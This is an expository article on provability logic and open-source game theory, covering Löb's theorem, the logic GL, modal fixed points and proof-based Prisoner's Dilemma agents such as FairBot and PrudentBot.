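# Provability logic and agents that reason about each other: fixed points, cooperation and the problem of unproved soundness

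## Programs that read each other and the theories they prove things in

Provability logic is the branch of mathematical logic that studies statements of the form "there is a proof of this sentence" and the general laws they obey. It grew out of Kurt Gödel's and Martin Löb's work on what formal systems can prove about themselves. More recently, logicians and game theorists have applied it to games between two computer programs that can read each other's source code, where each program, before moving, tries to prove what the other will do. This appears circular, because whether program A finds its proof depends on what program B does, which depends on whether B finds a proof about A. Provability logic expresses this dependence as an equation with exactly one solution, and for a wide class of programs that solution determines which ones cooperate with each other.

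In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call the wider field open-source game theory. They have human institutions in mind as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's code.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. Each of two players chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs, with the row player's first:

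| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets one unit more whatever the other player does, 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is also the cautious choice because it guarantees at least 1. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Yet both players would do better if both cooperated, since each would get 2 instead of 1.

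In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperating anyway. Two perfectly rational players in the same position, he said, will reason alike and choose alike, so each is choosing between payoffs of 2 and 1. Howard thought this "clearly an unusual argument" and replaced the players with programs to avoid debating free will and backwards causation.

In the resulting program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and returns C or D, and the players collect the payoffs in the table. Each player's move is now the choice of a program, and defection no longer dominates. The dominance argument compares C with D while holding the opponent's move fixed, but here that move may change with the code the opponent's program reads.

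Some rule has to cover programs that run forever. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, wrote his programs in a small language without loops, so every program halts. Howard set a time limit. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, allows a third rule, which treats a program that never halts as having played a default move, such as D.

The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D. The simplest program that uses its input compares the text of the opponent's code with its own, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. Preston McAfee described such a program in an unpublished article of 1984. Howard found it independently and called it MIRROR, and Tennenholtz later built a general theory on it. It is now usually called CliqueBot, the name that Barasz, Christiano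 and colleagues gave it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Howard imagined a tournament in which five copies of DefectBot and five of his MIRROR each play every other entrant once. Each DefectBot gets 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 against each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. Tennenholtz also showed that, in this and other games, text comparison can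 sustain any outcome that the players could produce by independent (possibly randomised) choices, so long as each player gets at least what the others could hold it down to. In Howard's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1.

For this to work, a program must have access to its own text. Howard achieves this by writing a set of instructions followed by a quoted copy of those instructions, so the program doesn't have to contain a full copy of itself, which would make it longer than itself. The instructions tell the program to check that the first part of the opponent's text matches the quotation and that the rest is the same quotation inside quotation marks. Programmers call this technique quining, and a logical form of it appears below.

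### Why comparing and simulating are not enough

CliqueBot rejects an opponent that behaves exactly as it does but is formatted differently or written in another language. If someone adds extra spaces to a line of Howard's program and changes the stored copy to match, the new program cooperates with its own copies but defects against the original. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for this reason.

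One repair is to give a program a list of approved opponents, but Barasz and colleagues object that all the thinking about who belongs on the list then happens outside the program. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else. The economist Mikio Nakayama defined programs that recognise a whole class of "kin", but if such a program exists, so does another that sacrifices itself. These repairs let programs cooperate with more opponents, but they still sort opponents by a fixed test on their code, although a player wants to know what the opponent will do.

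The obvious way to find out is to run the opponent's program and look. That is fine against DefectBot. But if the opponent has the same idea, then A runs B, which runs a copy of A, which runs a copy of B, and neither ever returns an answer. A time limit ends the regress without resolving it. Howard considered programs that simulate the opponent for N steps, copy its move if it finishes in time, and defect if it does not. Whatever N a designer picks, another designer can pick a larger one and forecast that program's moves, so no program stands at the top of the hierarchy. (A program that now and then cooperates without simulating does escape the regress; a later section takes up that approach.)

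Proofs are attractive here because they can establish what a program does without running it. A single short proof shows that DefectBot returns D against every possible opponent, whereas simulation would have to test the opponents one at a time. Proofs also do not depend on a program's spacing, and depend little on its programming language. Critch and colleagues stress that ordinary arithmetic can represent any computable function, so two agents written in different languages can still prove things about each other. The simplest agent of this kind, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. It is not yet clear that FairBot does any better than mutual simulation when it plays against itself. Working out what it does requires knowing what proofs are and what a proof system can prove about its own proofs.

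### Theories, code numbers and the box

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check mechanically. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic (PA). Its axioms describe zero, the operation of adding one, addition and multiplication, and include the principle of induction, by which a property holds of every natural number if it holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. Because a computer can check proofs mechanically, it can also search for them mechanically. Critch and colleagues' search routine goes through all strings up to a given length in alphabetical order and applies the checker to each. This would be far too slow in practice, but it is well defined.

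Statements in PA are about numbers. To express facts about programs, we use Gödel's method of giving every text a code number. Programs and complete records of their runs are both texts, so each has a code number. The statement "program p, given q as input, halts and returns C" then becomes the arithmetical statement that some number codes a record that begins with p and q, proceeds by legal steps, and ends with the output C.

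Proofs are also texts, so they have numbers too, and this gives two ways to talk about provability. The notation ⊢ φ means that the theory proves the sentence φ, and it is a statement about the theory made from outside it. The notation □φ stands for a sentence of arithmetic inside the theory, "some number codes a proof of φ". Because □φ is in PA's language and ⊢ φ is not, only □φ can be a line of a proof in PA. When more than one theory is involved, a subscript on the box or the turnstile shows which one is meant.

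Truth has to be defined separately from both. A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds in the standard model, which is the ordinary sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The model has to be specified because other structures also satisfy the axioms of PA. They contain all the ordinary numbers and further elements that counting never reaches. In such a structure, "some number codes a proof of φ" might hold because of one of the extra elements, which corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down. Barasz and colleagues therefore use the standard model to define their agents. An agent X is a formula of PA with a blank in it, and X cooperates with Y if the formula is true in the standard model when Y's code number fills the blank. This lets them treat an agent that searches through all proofs, which is not a real program because no finite search can establish that there is no proof.

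### What the theory can always prove

Suppose a program counts upward from 1 until it reaches a number whose square exceeds 10, then returns C if that number is even and D if it is odd. It tries 1, 2 and 3, whose squares are 1, 4 and 9, stops at 4, whose square is 16, and returns C. PA can prove this, and the proof is little more than the run written out with a reason for each step. Each of the four multiplications follows from the axioms by a short calculation, as does the fact that 4 is even. Together, these steps show that a record of the required kind exists.

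The same holds for any program. If it halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does. The claim that a program halts with a certain output is a Σ1 sentence (read "sigma-one"), meaning one that asserts that some mechanical search or computation succeeds. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, a result logicians call Σ1-completeness.

The proof may be long. An agent that can look only at proofs of ten characters or fewer will miss even a fact as simple as DefectBot returning D. Critch and colleagues use this example, and estimate that a billion characters (around 200,000 pages) would be ample in any reasonable proof language.

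No matching guarantee exists for searches that fail. Take a program that looks for an odd perfect number, an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. If there is one, the run that finds it supplies a proof. If there is none, the program runs forever, but no finite part of the run shows that it will. A proof would have to come from a general argument, which PA may or may not contain.

The sentence □φ is itself Σ1, since it asserts that a search for a proof succeeds. That accounts for two of the three laws known as the derivability conditions, on which nearly everything later rests:

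- Necessitation: if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ. If a proof of φ exists, PA can verify that it does.
- Distributivity: ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). A proof of "if φ then ψ", followed by a proof of φ, yields a proof of ψ in one more step, and PA can establish this fact about proofs.
- Internal necessitation: ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is the reasoning behind necessitation, carried out within PA.

The principle □φ → φ, which would allow PA to pass from "φ has a proof" to φ itself, is not among them. It is not as innocent as the others, although it seems to be.

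The last tool is self-reference, which the diagonal lemma provides. For any formula F(x) about a number x, there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code number of ψ. The construction reuses Howard's quotation trick. Self-applying a formula means substituting the formula's own code number for its variable. Let B(x) be the formula "F holds of the code number of the sentence obtained by self-applying formula number x", and let ψ be the sentence obtained by self-applying B. Then ψ is true exactly when F holds of the code number of ψ. PA can compute the code numbers involved, so it proves this equivalence. The lemma allows formulas such as CliqueBot and FairBot to refer to themselves, and Kleene's recursion theorem does the same for programs.

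### Consistency and the tower above PA

A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, written ⊥. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it is useless as a guide. PA can express its own consistency as ¬□⊥, "no number codes a proof of a contradiction". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, it does not prove this sentence. The same holds for any theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, the theorem does not rule out a conclusive argument for consistency by means outside the theory, and many theories have one.

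This limits what PA can prove about even the simplest opponent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but, as Barasz and colleagues point out, if PA is consistent it cannot prove that there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, and PA can verify this. So if PA proved that some particular sentence has no PA proof, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

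Adding the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA removes the difficulty. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so by necessitation it also proves that this fact is provable. If "DefectBot cooperates" were provable too, distributivity would give a proof of ⊥, which the new axiom rules out. Logicians call the enlarged theory PA+1. Like PA, it cannot prove its own consistency, so one can extend it in the same way, with each PA+(n+1) defined as PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. If the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, so are the axioms of all these theories. Some of the agents in later sections use two of the theories at once.

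A consistent theory can still prove false sentences, however. Consider PA with the opposite axiom, □⊥, which states that PA proves a contradiction. If PA is consistent, then so is this theory, because a contradiction in it would give PA a proof of ¬□⊥. Yet the new axiom is false, because it states that a search for a contradiction in PA succeeds, and in the standard model that search never ends. A theory that never falsely proves that a search or computation succeeds is Σ1-sound. A theory that proves only sentences true in the standard model is sound. Soundness implies Σ1-soundness, which implies consistency, and neither converse holds.

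These distinctions matter when a program acts on a proof. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBot is unexploitable "presuming that Peano Arithmetic is sound". Levine assumes only that PA proves nothing false about the outputs of the programs in question. Oesterheld mentions that if PA is inconsistent, agents that cooperate on finding a proof always find one, and so cooperate with everybody, including DefectBot. Most mathematicians accept that PA is sound, but an agent might use a stronger theory whose soundness is less certain, or face an opponent that uses a different theory. By Gödel's theorem, an agent cannot in general use its own theory to prove that the theory is sound. We therefore need to know what must be true of a theory for an agent to be right to act on its proofs.

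## Löb's theorem and the fixed points of provability logic

An agent that acts on its proofs relies on the principle □φ → φ, that what has a proof is true. If PA is sound, every instance of this principle is true, so one might expect PA to prove at least the harmless ones. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows how few of them it proves:

> If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ, so the implication is never needed to derive φ. For example, nobody knows whether PA proves that there are no odd perfect numbers. If it doesn't, it also cannot prove "if PA proves that there are no odd perfect numbers, then there are none". PA+1 can prove this implication. If there were an odd perfect number, PA would prove that it exists, so a PA proof that there are none would make PA inconsistent, contrary to the extra axiom of PA+1.

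Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether a sentence h is provable if PA proves it equivalent to its own provability, that is, if ⊢ h ↔ □h. It is, because one half of the equivalence is □h → h, so by Löb's theorem PA proves h. Without the theorem, h seems just as likely to be unprovable and therefore false as provable and therefore true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls Löb's answer surprising.

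The sentence 0 = 1 shows what goes wrong with the other answer. It is false, and if PA is consistent it has no proof, so "0 = 1 ↔ □(0 = 1)" is true. But PA cannot prove that equivalence. If it could, then since it refutes 0 = 1, it could also prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Henkin required PA to *prove* the equivalence, and this stronger requirement leaves only one answer.

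### The proof, line by line

Suppose ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Necessitation, from the left-to-right half of line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Distributivity, from line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Distributivity again, from line 3 |
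| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | Internal necessitation |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 8 | ψ | Line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1 |
| 9 | □ψ | Necessitation, from line 8 |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

The assumption enters only at line 7, so lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ whatever. This gives a version of the theorem that PA itself can prove. By line 6, □φ → φ implies □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ by line 1. So PA proves (□φ → φ) → ψ. Necessitation and distributivity turn this into □(□φ → φ) → □ψ, and line 6 then gives

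> ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Apart from the diagonal lemma, the argument uses only the three derivability conditions and ordinary propositional reasoning. It therefore applies to any theory whose provability formula meets those conditions. (Some other ways of formalising "has a proof" do not meet them, and a later section discusses a case where Löb's theorem fails.)

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The implication □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. So if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves ⊥.

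Conversely, one can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's, which may make it look less like a trick. Suppose again that PA proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as an axiom. The new theory proves ¬□φ. PA proves φ exactly when adding ¬φ to PA leads to a contradiction, so ¬□φ amounts to the claim that the new theory is consistent. The new theory thus proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so PA proves φ.

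### The logic GL

None of this reasoning depends on what φ is about. It uses only the logical connectives and the box, so we can study it in a much simpler language than that of arithmetic. The formulas of this language contain letters such as p and q, the contradiction ⊥, the usual connectives and □. The logic is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. It has three kinds of axiom and two rules:

- Axioms: all propositional tautologies, all formulas □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and all formulas □(□A → A) → □A.
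- Rules: from A and A → B, infer B; from A, infer □A.

The last axiom is the version of Löb's theorem that PA proves about itself. Smiley was the first to write it as a modal principle, in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics that had nothing to do with arithmetic.

Internal necessitation, □A → □□A, is not listed as an axiom because it can be derived in GL. Let B be the formula A ∧ □A. Since □B implies □A, the formula A implies □B → B. Applying □ to both sides shows that □A implies □(□B → B). This implies □B by Löb's axiom, and □B implies □□A.

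The principle □A → A is missing for a different reason. Adding all its instances to GL would make the logic inconsistent. From □⊥ → ⊥ we could infer □(□⊥ → ⊥), the last axiom would then give □⊥, and □⊥ → ⊥ would give ⊥. In the logic of knowledge, by contrast, □A → A is usually an axiom, because nobody can know something false. Reading the box of GL as "the agent knows" is therefore a mistake, even for an agent that believes only what it has proved.

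GL also proves □¬□A → □B for all A and B. In arithmetical terms, if PA proves that even one sentence is unprovable in PA, then PA proves every sentence. The difficulty with DefectBot in the previous section is an instance of this.

A modal formula becomes a sentence of arithmetic when we replace each of its letters with an arithmetical sentence and read the box as PA's provability formula. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained from it in this way. The direction from GL to PA is easy, because the axioms and rules of GL correspond to facts about PA that we have already seen. For the other direction, Solovay's method takes any formula that GL does not prove and constructs arithmetical sentences for its letters that make the result unprovable in PA. For example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p. It follows that there is a sentence of arithmetic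 that PA neither proves nor refutes, which is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for PA.

Working in GL is useful because a mechanical procedure can decide whether GL proves a given formula, whereas none can decide in general whether PA proves a given sentence. The problem for GL is PSPACE-complete, so the procedure is probably slow in the worst case, but *A primer on provability logic*, an introduction for work on agents, suggests that the formulas of interest may be short enough for this not to matter. The primer also recommends using Solovay's theorem in reverse, showing that GL proves something by giving a general argument that PA proves it, instead of memorising the axioms of GL.

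Solovay's theorem holds well beyond PA. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, de Jongh and others showed in 1991 that GL is the provability logic of any Σ1-sound theory that contains a certain modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms have a sufficiently simple description. The theory PA + □⊥ from the previous section is not Σ1-sound. It proves its own inconsistency, but GL does not prove □⊥, so GL does not capture everything the theory proves about its own proofs. All the theorems of GL still hold for it, because that half of Solovay's result needs only the derivability conditions.

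Because GL fits many theories, it cannot distinguish between them. It also has no quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"). The obvious quantified version of GL is incomplete for PA and loses the fixed-point property described below. Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no mechanically listable set of axioms yields exactly the quantified provability logic of PA.

### Worlds in place of proofs

There is another way to find out what GL proves, which involves no derivations at all. Take a finite collection of "worlds", some of which lie below others. The order must be transitive, so that anything below a world that is below w is itself below w, and irreflexive, so that no world is below itself. Give each letter a truth value at each world. The connectives work separately at each world in the usual way, and the box has the rule

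> □A is true at w exactly when A is true at every world below w.

At a world with nothing below it, □A is true for every A, including ⊥. One can think of such a world as one where the theory is inconsistent, like the non-standard structures from the previous section in which □⊥ holds.

Löb's axiom is true at every world of such a model. Suppose □A is false at w. Then A is false at some world below w. Let v be a lowest such world, which exists because the model is finite and the order has no loops. Every world below v is also below w, so A is true at all of them by the choice of v, and □A is true at v. But A is false at v, so □A → A is false at v, and □(□A → A) is false at w. So whenever □(□A → A) is true at a world, □A is true there.

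The other axioms and the rules are easy to check, so every theorem of GL is true at every world of every such model. Krister Segerberg proved the converse in 1971, apparently unaware that GL was connected to arithmetic. If a formula is true at every world of every finite, transitive and irreflexive model, GL proves it. Infinite models are also allowed, as long as no path downwards goes on forever. This result underlies the decision procedure for GL, which searches models up to a certain size for a world where the formula is false. Solovay's proof begins with such a world and imitates its model in arithmetic.

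### Evaluating sentences rank by rank

Sentences without letters, such as ¬□⊥ or □□⊥ → □⊥, are especially easy. A world has rank 0 if nothing lies below it. Any other world has a rank one higher than the highest rank below it. A world of rank 3, for instance, has worlds of ranks 0, 1 and 2 below it and no others. With no letters to vary from world to world, the truth value of the sentence depends only on the rank, and we can calculate it in order:

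> □A is true at rank n exactly when A is true at all ranks from 0 to n − 1.

| Sentence | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Settled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | true | false | true | true | true |

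GL and PA each prove such a sentence exactly when it is true at every rank. None of the sentences in the table is true at every rank, but □⊥ and □¬□⊥ have the same value at each rank, so PA proves that they are equivalent. This equivalence is Gödel's second theorem formalized in PA, and it means that PA proves its own consistency if and only if PA is inconsistent.

The values always settle because each boxed part of a sentence changes its value at most once. A boxed sentence □A is true at rank 0, and if A fails at some rank, □A is false at all higher ranks. The value of □A can change only because A fails at rank 0 or because another box changed one rank earlier, so a sentence with k boxes has settled by rank k.

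The settled value is also the sentence's truth value for the ordinary natural numbers. This follows from a result that *On GL* (Boolos, 2010) describes as one of the oldest in the subject. Every sentence without letters is provably equivalent to one built from sentences of the form □ⁱ⊥ (⊥ with i boxes in front of it) using only the ordinary connectives. If PA is sound, all sentences of this form are false of the ordinary numbers, because PA does not prove ⊥, does not prove that it proves ⊥, and so on. At a high enough rank, those used in the equivalent sentence are all false too, so the original sentence has the same truth value there as it does for the ordinary numbers.

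The ranks also show how strong a theory must be to prove a sentence. The axioms that PA+n adds to PA amount to ¬□ⁿ⊥, which is true at rank n and above and false below it. So PA+n proves a sentence without letters exactly when the sentence is true at every rank from n upwards. From the table, PA+1 proves ¬□⊥. The sentence □□⊥ → □⊥ means that if PA proves itself inconsistent, then it is inconsistent. This is false at rank 1 and true from rank 2 on, so PA+2 proves it but PA+1 does not.

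### Equations with exactly one solution

Henkin's sentence satisfies the equation p ↔ □p, and Gödel's satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. In each equation, the unknown p occurs on both sides. The diagonal lemma guarantees that such equations have solutions, but the solutions it gives refer to themselves through their own code numbers, and the lemma does not establish whether there are others. A much stronger result holds for modal equations.

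A formula is modalized in p if p occurs in it only inside boxes. Thus ¬□p and □(p → q) are modalized in p, but p ∧ □p is not. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if A(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula H such that

> GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H),

where H does not contain p and contains no letters that are not already in A(p). H is called a fixed point of A(p). The self-reference has disappeared, because H is an ordinary formula that one can write down without any quotation trick. H is also unique up to provable equivalence: as Boolos (1994), in *The fixed point theorem*, shows, GL proves any two fixed points equivalent.

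The models show why the equation cannot have two different solutions. Suppose p and p′ both satisfy it at every world of a model. At rank 0 every box is true, whatever is inside it. Since the unknown occurs only inside boxes, p and p′ have the same value at rank 0. At rank 1 the boxes depend only on values at rank 0, so p and p′ agree there too, and so on upwards. In *On Modal µ-Calculus and Gödel-Löb Logic*, Alberucci and Facchini (2008) also base their proof of uniqueness on the fact that no downward path in these models is endless.

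If p occurs outside a box, this argument fails, because the value of p at a world may depend on itself. The equation p ↔ ¬p has no solution, while every sentence is a solution of p ↔ p. Something similar happens when each player's move depends directly on the other's move instead of on a proof about it. Barasz and colleagues point out that an earlier approach of this kind, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, often gives several fixed points or none.

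For programs we need uniqueness in a slightly different form. The sentence "this program returns C" is a sentence of arithmetic, and nothing guarantees in advance that it is equivalent to any modal formula. Barasz and colleagues deal with this by starting from the uniqueness theorem as it stands in Per Lindström's 1996 introduction to provability logic. Write ⊡B for B ∧ □B. Then GL proves

> ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ∧ ⊡(p′ ↔ A(p′)) → (p ↔ p′).

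When we replace p and p′ with any two sentences of arithmetic, PA proves the resulting implication, by the easy half of Solovay's theorem. If PA also proves that each sentence satisfies the equation, then by necessitation it proves that those facts are provable, and so it proves everything to the left of the arrow. PA therefore proves the two sentences equivalent, however differently they are constructed. The boxes inside ⊡ are essential. The false sentence 0 = 1 satisfies Henkin's equation, but PA can't prove that it does, so it doesn't count as a second solution.

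### Solving the equations

When an equation has no letters apart from p, the rank-by-rank method solves it. Take p ↔ ¬□p. At rank 0, □p is true, so p is false. At rank 1, □p is false because p was false at rank 0, so p is true. At rank 2 and above, □p is still false for the same reason, so p remains true. The values are false, true, true, true, and so on, which are the values of ¬□⊥. Two more equations work in the same way:

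| Equation | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | true | true | true | true | ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | true | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | false | □⊥ |

The symbol ⊤ stands for a trivially true sentence. So Henkin's sentence is provable, and Gödel's sentence, which seems to be only about itself, is equivalent to the consistency of PA. The third equation describes a sentence equivalent to its own refutability. If PA is consistent, this sentence is false, but PA cannot refute it, since that would mean proving ¬□⊥.

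This procedure always produces a formula, because the values settle after finitely many ranks and every pattern that settles is the pattern of some combination of the sentences □ⁱ⊥. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* presents a version of the procedure. If the right-hand side is a single box, replacing p on the right with ⊤ is even quicker. For example, p ↔ □p gives □⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤, and p ↔ □¬p gives □¬⊤, which is equivalent to □⊥.

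Equations with other letters need more care, because worlds of the same rank may give those letters different values. One can still check a proposed solution by substituting it. For the equation p ↔ (□p → q), the solution is □q → q. Substituting this for p on the right gives □(□q → q) → q. By Löb's axiom, □(□q → q) implies □q, and the converse holds because q implies □q → q. So the right-hand side is equivalent to □q → q. With φ in place of q, this is the equation that defined the self-referential sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem, so ψ is equivalent to □φ → φ, which is the theorem's assumption.

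Several general algorithms find solutions when the formula contains letters other than p. Lindström's *Note on Some Fixed Point Constructions in Provability Logic* gives a short proof that Sambin's original algorithm works. Alberucci and Facchini's method repeatedly substitutes the formula into itself and then replaces the remaining unknowns with ⊤ or ⊥. It needs only a few rounds, although the result may be longer than necessary. For p ↔ ¬□p it yields ¬□¬□¬□¬□⊤, which simplifies to ¬□⊥. They also solve p ↔ (□(p → q) → □¬p), whose solution, □(□⊥ → q) → □⊥, would be hard to guess.

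Two programs that reason about each other give rise to two equations with two unknowns. *A primer on provability logic* states the fixed point theorem for any number of equations, provided that all the unknowns occur only inside boxes. The proof solves one equation at a time and substitutes the result into the others, as in school algebra. Without other letters, we can again work upwards by rank, calculating all the unknowns at each rank before moving to the next. Consider the pair p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p:

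| Unknown | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | false | false | false | □⊥ |
| q | false | false | true | true | ¬□□⊥ |

At rank 1, q is still false because p was true at rank 0. At rank 2, □p is false because p fails at rank 1, so q is true. For the ordinary numbers, p is false and q is true, but proving the first fact takes PA+1 and proving the second takes PA+2. Uniqueness also carries over to arithmetic. If PA proves that two sentences of arithmetic satisfy this pair of equations, then it proves the first equivalent to □⊥ and the second equivalent to ¬□□⊥. This holds even if the sentences are about the outputs of two programs and mention neither consistency nor proof.

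## Agents written as modal formulas

Write X(Y) for the arithmetical sentence "X cooperates with Y", so that ¬X(Y) means that X defects. FairBot (FB) is then an agent for which PA proves, for every opponent X,

> FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

The diagonal lemma lets FairBot's own code appear on the right-hand side. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, and a later section covers how much soundness this requires.

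Against an exact copy of itself, FairBot is easy to analyse. The sentence FB(FB) satisfies Henkin's equation p ↔ □p, so PA proves it and FairBot cooperates. CliqueBot also manages that much. The match that matters is between two FairBots written by different people in different programming languages. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The definitions of the two programs give □B → A and □A → B, and the rest is short:

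| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | The two definitions |
| 2 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of both sentences yields a proof of each |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem |

The argument uses only those two implications about the programs, so their spacing, programming language and choice of code numbers do not matter. Within limits, the two programs can also search for proofs in different theories.

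LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. His first version, in the 2010 post *AI cooperation in practice*, was a program that checks all proofs up to some enormous length and cooperates if it finds one showing that it and its opponent return the same value. Slepnev wanted to formalise a strategy of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, roughly "cooperate if you expect the other player to do whatever you do". Until then, people could implement that strategy only by comparing source code.

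*Is there only one FairBot?*, an online discussion of such definitions, points out that Slepnev's program is equivalent to FairBot if we ignore the length limit. Let p be the program's cooperation and q its opponent's. Then p ↔ □(p ↔ q), and since p occurs only inside a box, this equation has one solution, □q. Substituting □q for p on the right gives □(□q ↔ q), which implies □(□q → q) and hence □q by Löb's axiom. Conversely, if q is provable then so is □q, and therefore so is their equivalence.

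### Why the circle ends in cooperation

The proof above rules out mutual defection between two FairBots, but one can follow every line of it and still wonder why they cooperate, because mutual defection looks just as coherent. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* describes mutual defection as a possible "circle of suspicion", in which I defect because you might defect, and you might defect because I might.

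FairBot cooperates when a proof search succeeds and defects when the search fails. PA can prove that such a search succeeds but, if PA is consistent, it can never prove that one fails. A proof that one FairBot cooperates therefore leads to a proof that the other does, but there is no comparable step for defection. The possible worlds of the previous section show the same asymmetry. At rank 0 every boxed sentence is true, so both FairBots cooperate. At rank 1 each box depends only on rank 0, so both cooperate again, and so on upwards. No rank can be the lowest at which one of them defects, which rules out mutual defection.

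The result therefore depends on which of the opponent's moves the agents try to prove. Two agents that cooperate by default and defect exactly when they can prove that the opponent defects will always defect against each other, even though they seem more generous. The proof is the same four lines as above, with A and B now standing for the two defections.

Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. A player facing a FairBot could score more than 2 only by defecting while the FairBot cooperates, which never happens if PA is sound. Slepnev uses this argument in a 2012 draft, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, and it applies to any two unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other. A player may switch to any program, including one that doesn't use proofs.

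### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, since "CooperateBot cooperates" is trivially provable. It gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Some might consider this no fault, or even a virtue, because exploiting an opponent that always cooperates seems mean.

LaVictoire and colleagues reply that the word "opponent" invites us to imagine a person. They give the example of someone with a common cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus's "choice" is whether to mutate and make its host ill enough to go to hospital, where it might start an outbreak. It almost certainly won't mutate this way, so with suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. Even so, nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends. Barasz and colleagues make the same point about a rock that happened not to fall on you.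 They add that some things matter to us even though they cannot predict our actions, and if we would rather cooperate with such a thing than exploit it, the payoffs were never those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

They therefore looked for an agent that cooperates with itself and with FairBot, cannot be exploited, and defects against CooperateBot. An earlier candidate called Masquerade did almost all of this but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. Two of the team, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, then wrote a program that calculates the outcomes of such matches, and with its help the group found PrudentBot (PB):

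> PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)),

where DB is DefectBot. The first half is FairBot's condition. The second half requires a proof that X defects against DefectBot, and allows that proof to assume that PA is consistent. In other words, it requires a proof in PA+1. CooperateBot fails this second test because it cooperates with DefectBot too.

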